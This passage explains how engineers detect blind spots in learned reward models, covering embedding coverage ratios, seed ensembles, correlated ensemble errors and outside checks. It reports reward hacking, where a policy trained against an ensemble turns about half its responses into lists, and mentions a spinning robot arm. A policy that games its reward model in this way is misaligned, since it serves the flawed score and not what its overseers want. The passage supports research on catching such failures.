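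Some newer reward models can adapt to such evidence without retraining. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents one that updates a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations supplied at the time of use. These could include a demonstration with lava.

### Checking embeddings and comparing seeds

An engineer can adapt the rank test to a model with a linear head by measuring how well the training pairs cover each new choice. She computes H from the embeddings of the training pairs. For two options in deployment, she takes the difference of their embeddings, d, and calculates

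λ dᵀH⁻¹d / (d · d)

This ratio is 1 if training left the prior variance along d unchanged, and close to 0 if training greatly reduced it. A high value can alert her to a feature that nobody listed. She can then work out what is new about the two options and ask Alice to choose between them. *RewardUQ* calculates a similar score, but from the embedding of a single response. Its score therefore also includes uncertainty about anything that depends only on the prompt, even though that uncertainty doesn't affect a choice between two answers to the same prompt.

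*RewardUQ* also leaves out the factor s to save computation. Since s is at most 1/4, the omission overstates the information from each training pair at least fourfold, though it makes no difference along a strictly unconstrained direction.

The ratio is low for the spoon behind the head. Distance to the mouth varied throughout training, so that feature counts as well covered under a linear check. The check cannot detect that the true reward changes direction beyond the range of the data. It also fails if the network gives lava and reddish dirt the same embedding. Fine-tuning the whole network could cause this by discarding differences that didn't help predict the training preferences.

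A second check is to train several models with different random seeds and compare their rewards on deployment inputs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) did this with ten heads on one shared language model and found that they gave different rewards to the same responses, despite being trained on the same data. When linear heads are trained without a penalty, differences in their rewards for lava reflect the spread of their initial weights. But an ordinary penalty shrinks every head's lava weight to nearly zero, so all ten heads would give lava nearly the same reward even though the data contain no evidence about it. One method in *RewardUQ* avoids this by penalising each head's distance from its own random initial weights.

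Heads can also disagree because each adds a different constant to all its rewards for a prompt. This disagreement doesn't matter, since the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. For the same reason, comparisons can't determine the constant, which is what spoiled Rob's first worst-case planner. *RewardUQ* and Eisenstein and colleagues both add a training term that keeps the rewards centred near zero.

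Combining five reward models helps. In one summarisation test by Eisenstein and colleagues, responses chosen with a single reward model beat the original system's responses 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. But a larger reward model trained on the same data scored these comparisons, and it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

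Other errors remained in every ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the system's responses were formatted that way. The models all rewarded lists, so comparing their scores did not reveal the error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limit applies to any method that uses only the models' scores. Suppose every model overrates a response by the same amount. The scores would be identical if the response really were that much better and the models had made no shared error. They also give formulas for J models whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ. The error of the average score has variance σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), and the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, provided that the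 models don't have different constant offsets. With five models and σ² = 1, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

As the errors of the ensemble's members become more alike, their average gets worse and their disagreement falls. To detect a shared error, the engineer needs information from outside the ensemble, preferably from two sources that make mistakes for different reasons. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining an exact verifier with a held-out judge. In the lava example, Alice's answer to a question about lava would be such a source.

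*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, likewise advises against using disagreement alone as an anomaly score. It also warns that autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct familiar inputs, sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar ones well. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some unconstrained weights, such as the weight on a target that every training run reached.

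The engineer can catch some of the remaining problems by optimising a policy in simulation and comparing its behaviour with the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found the growth in lists this way, and comparing joint speeds would have exposed the spinning arm. But she has to choose which properties to compare, and she can't use a simulation without lava to see what the policy would do when it encounters lava.
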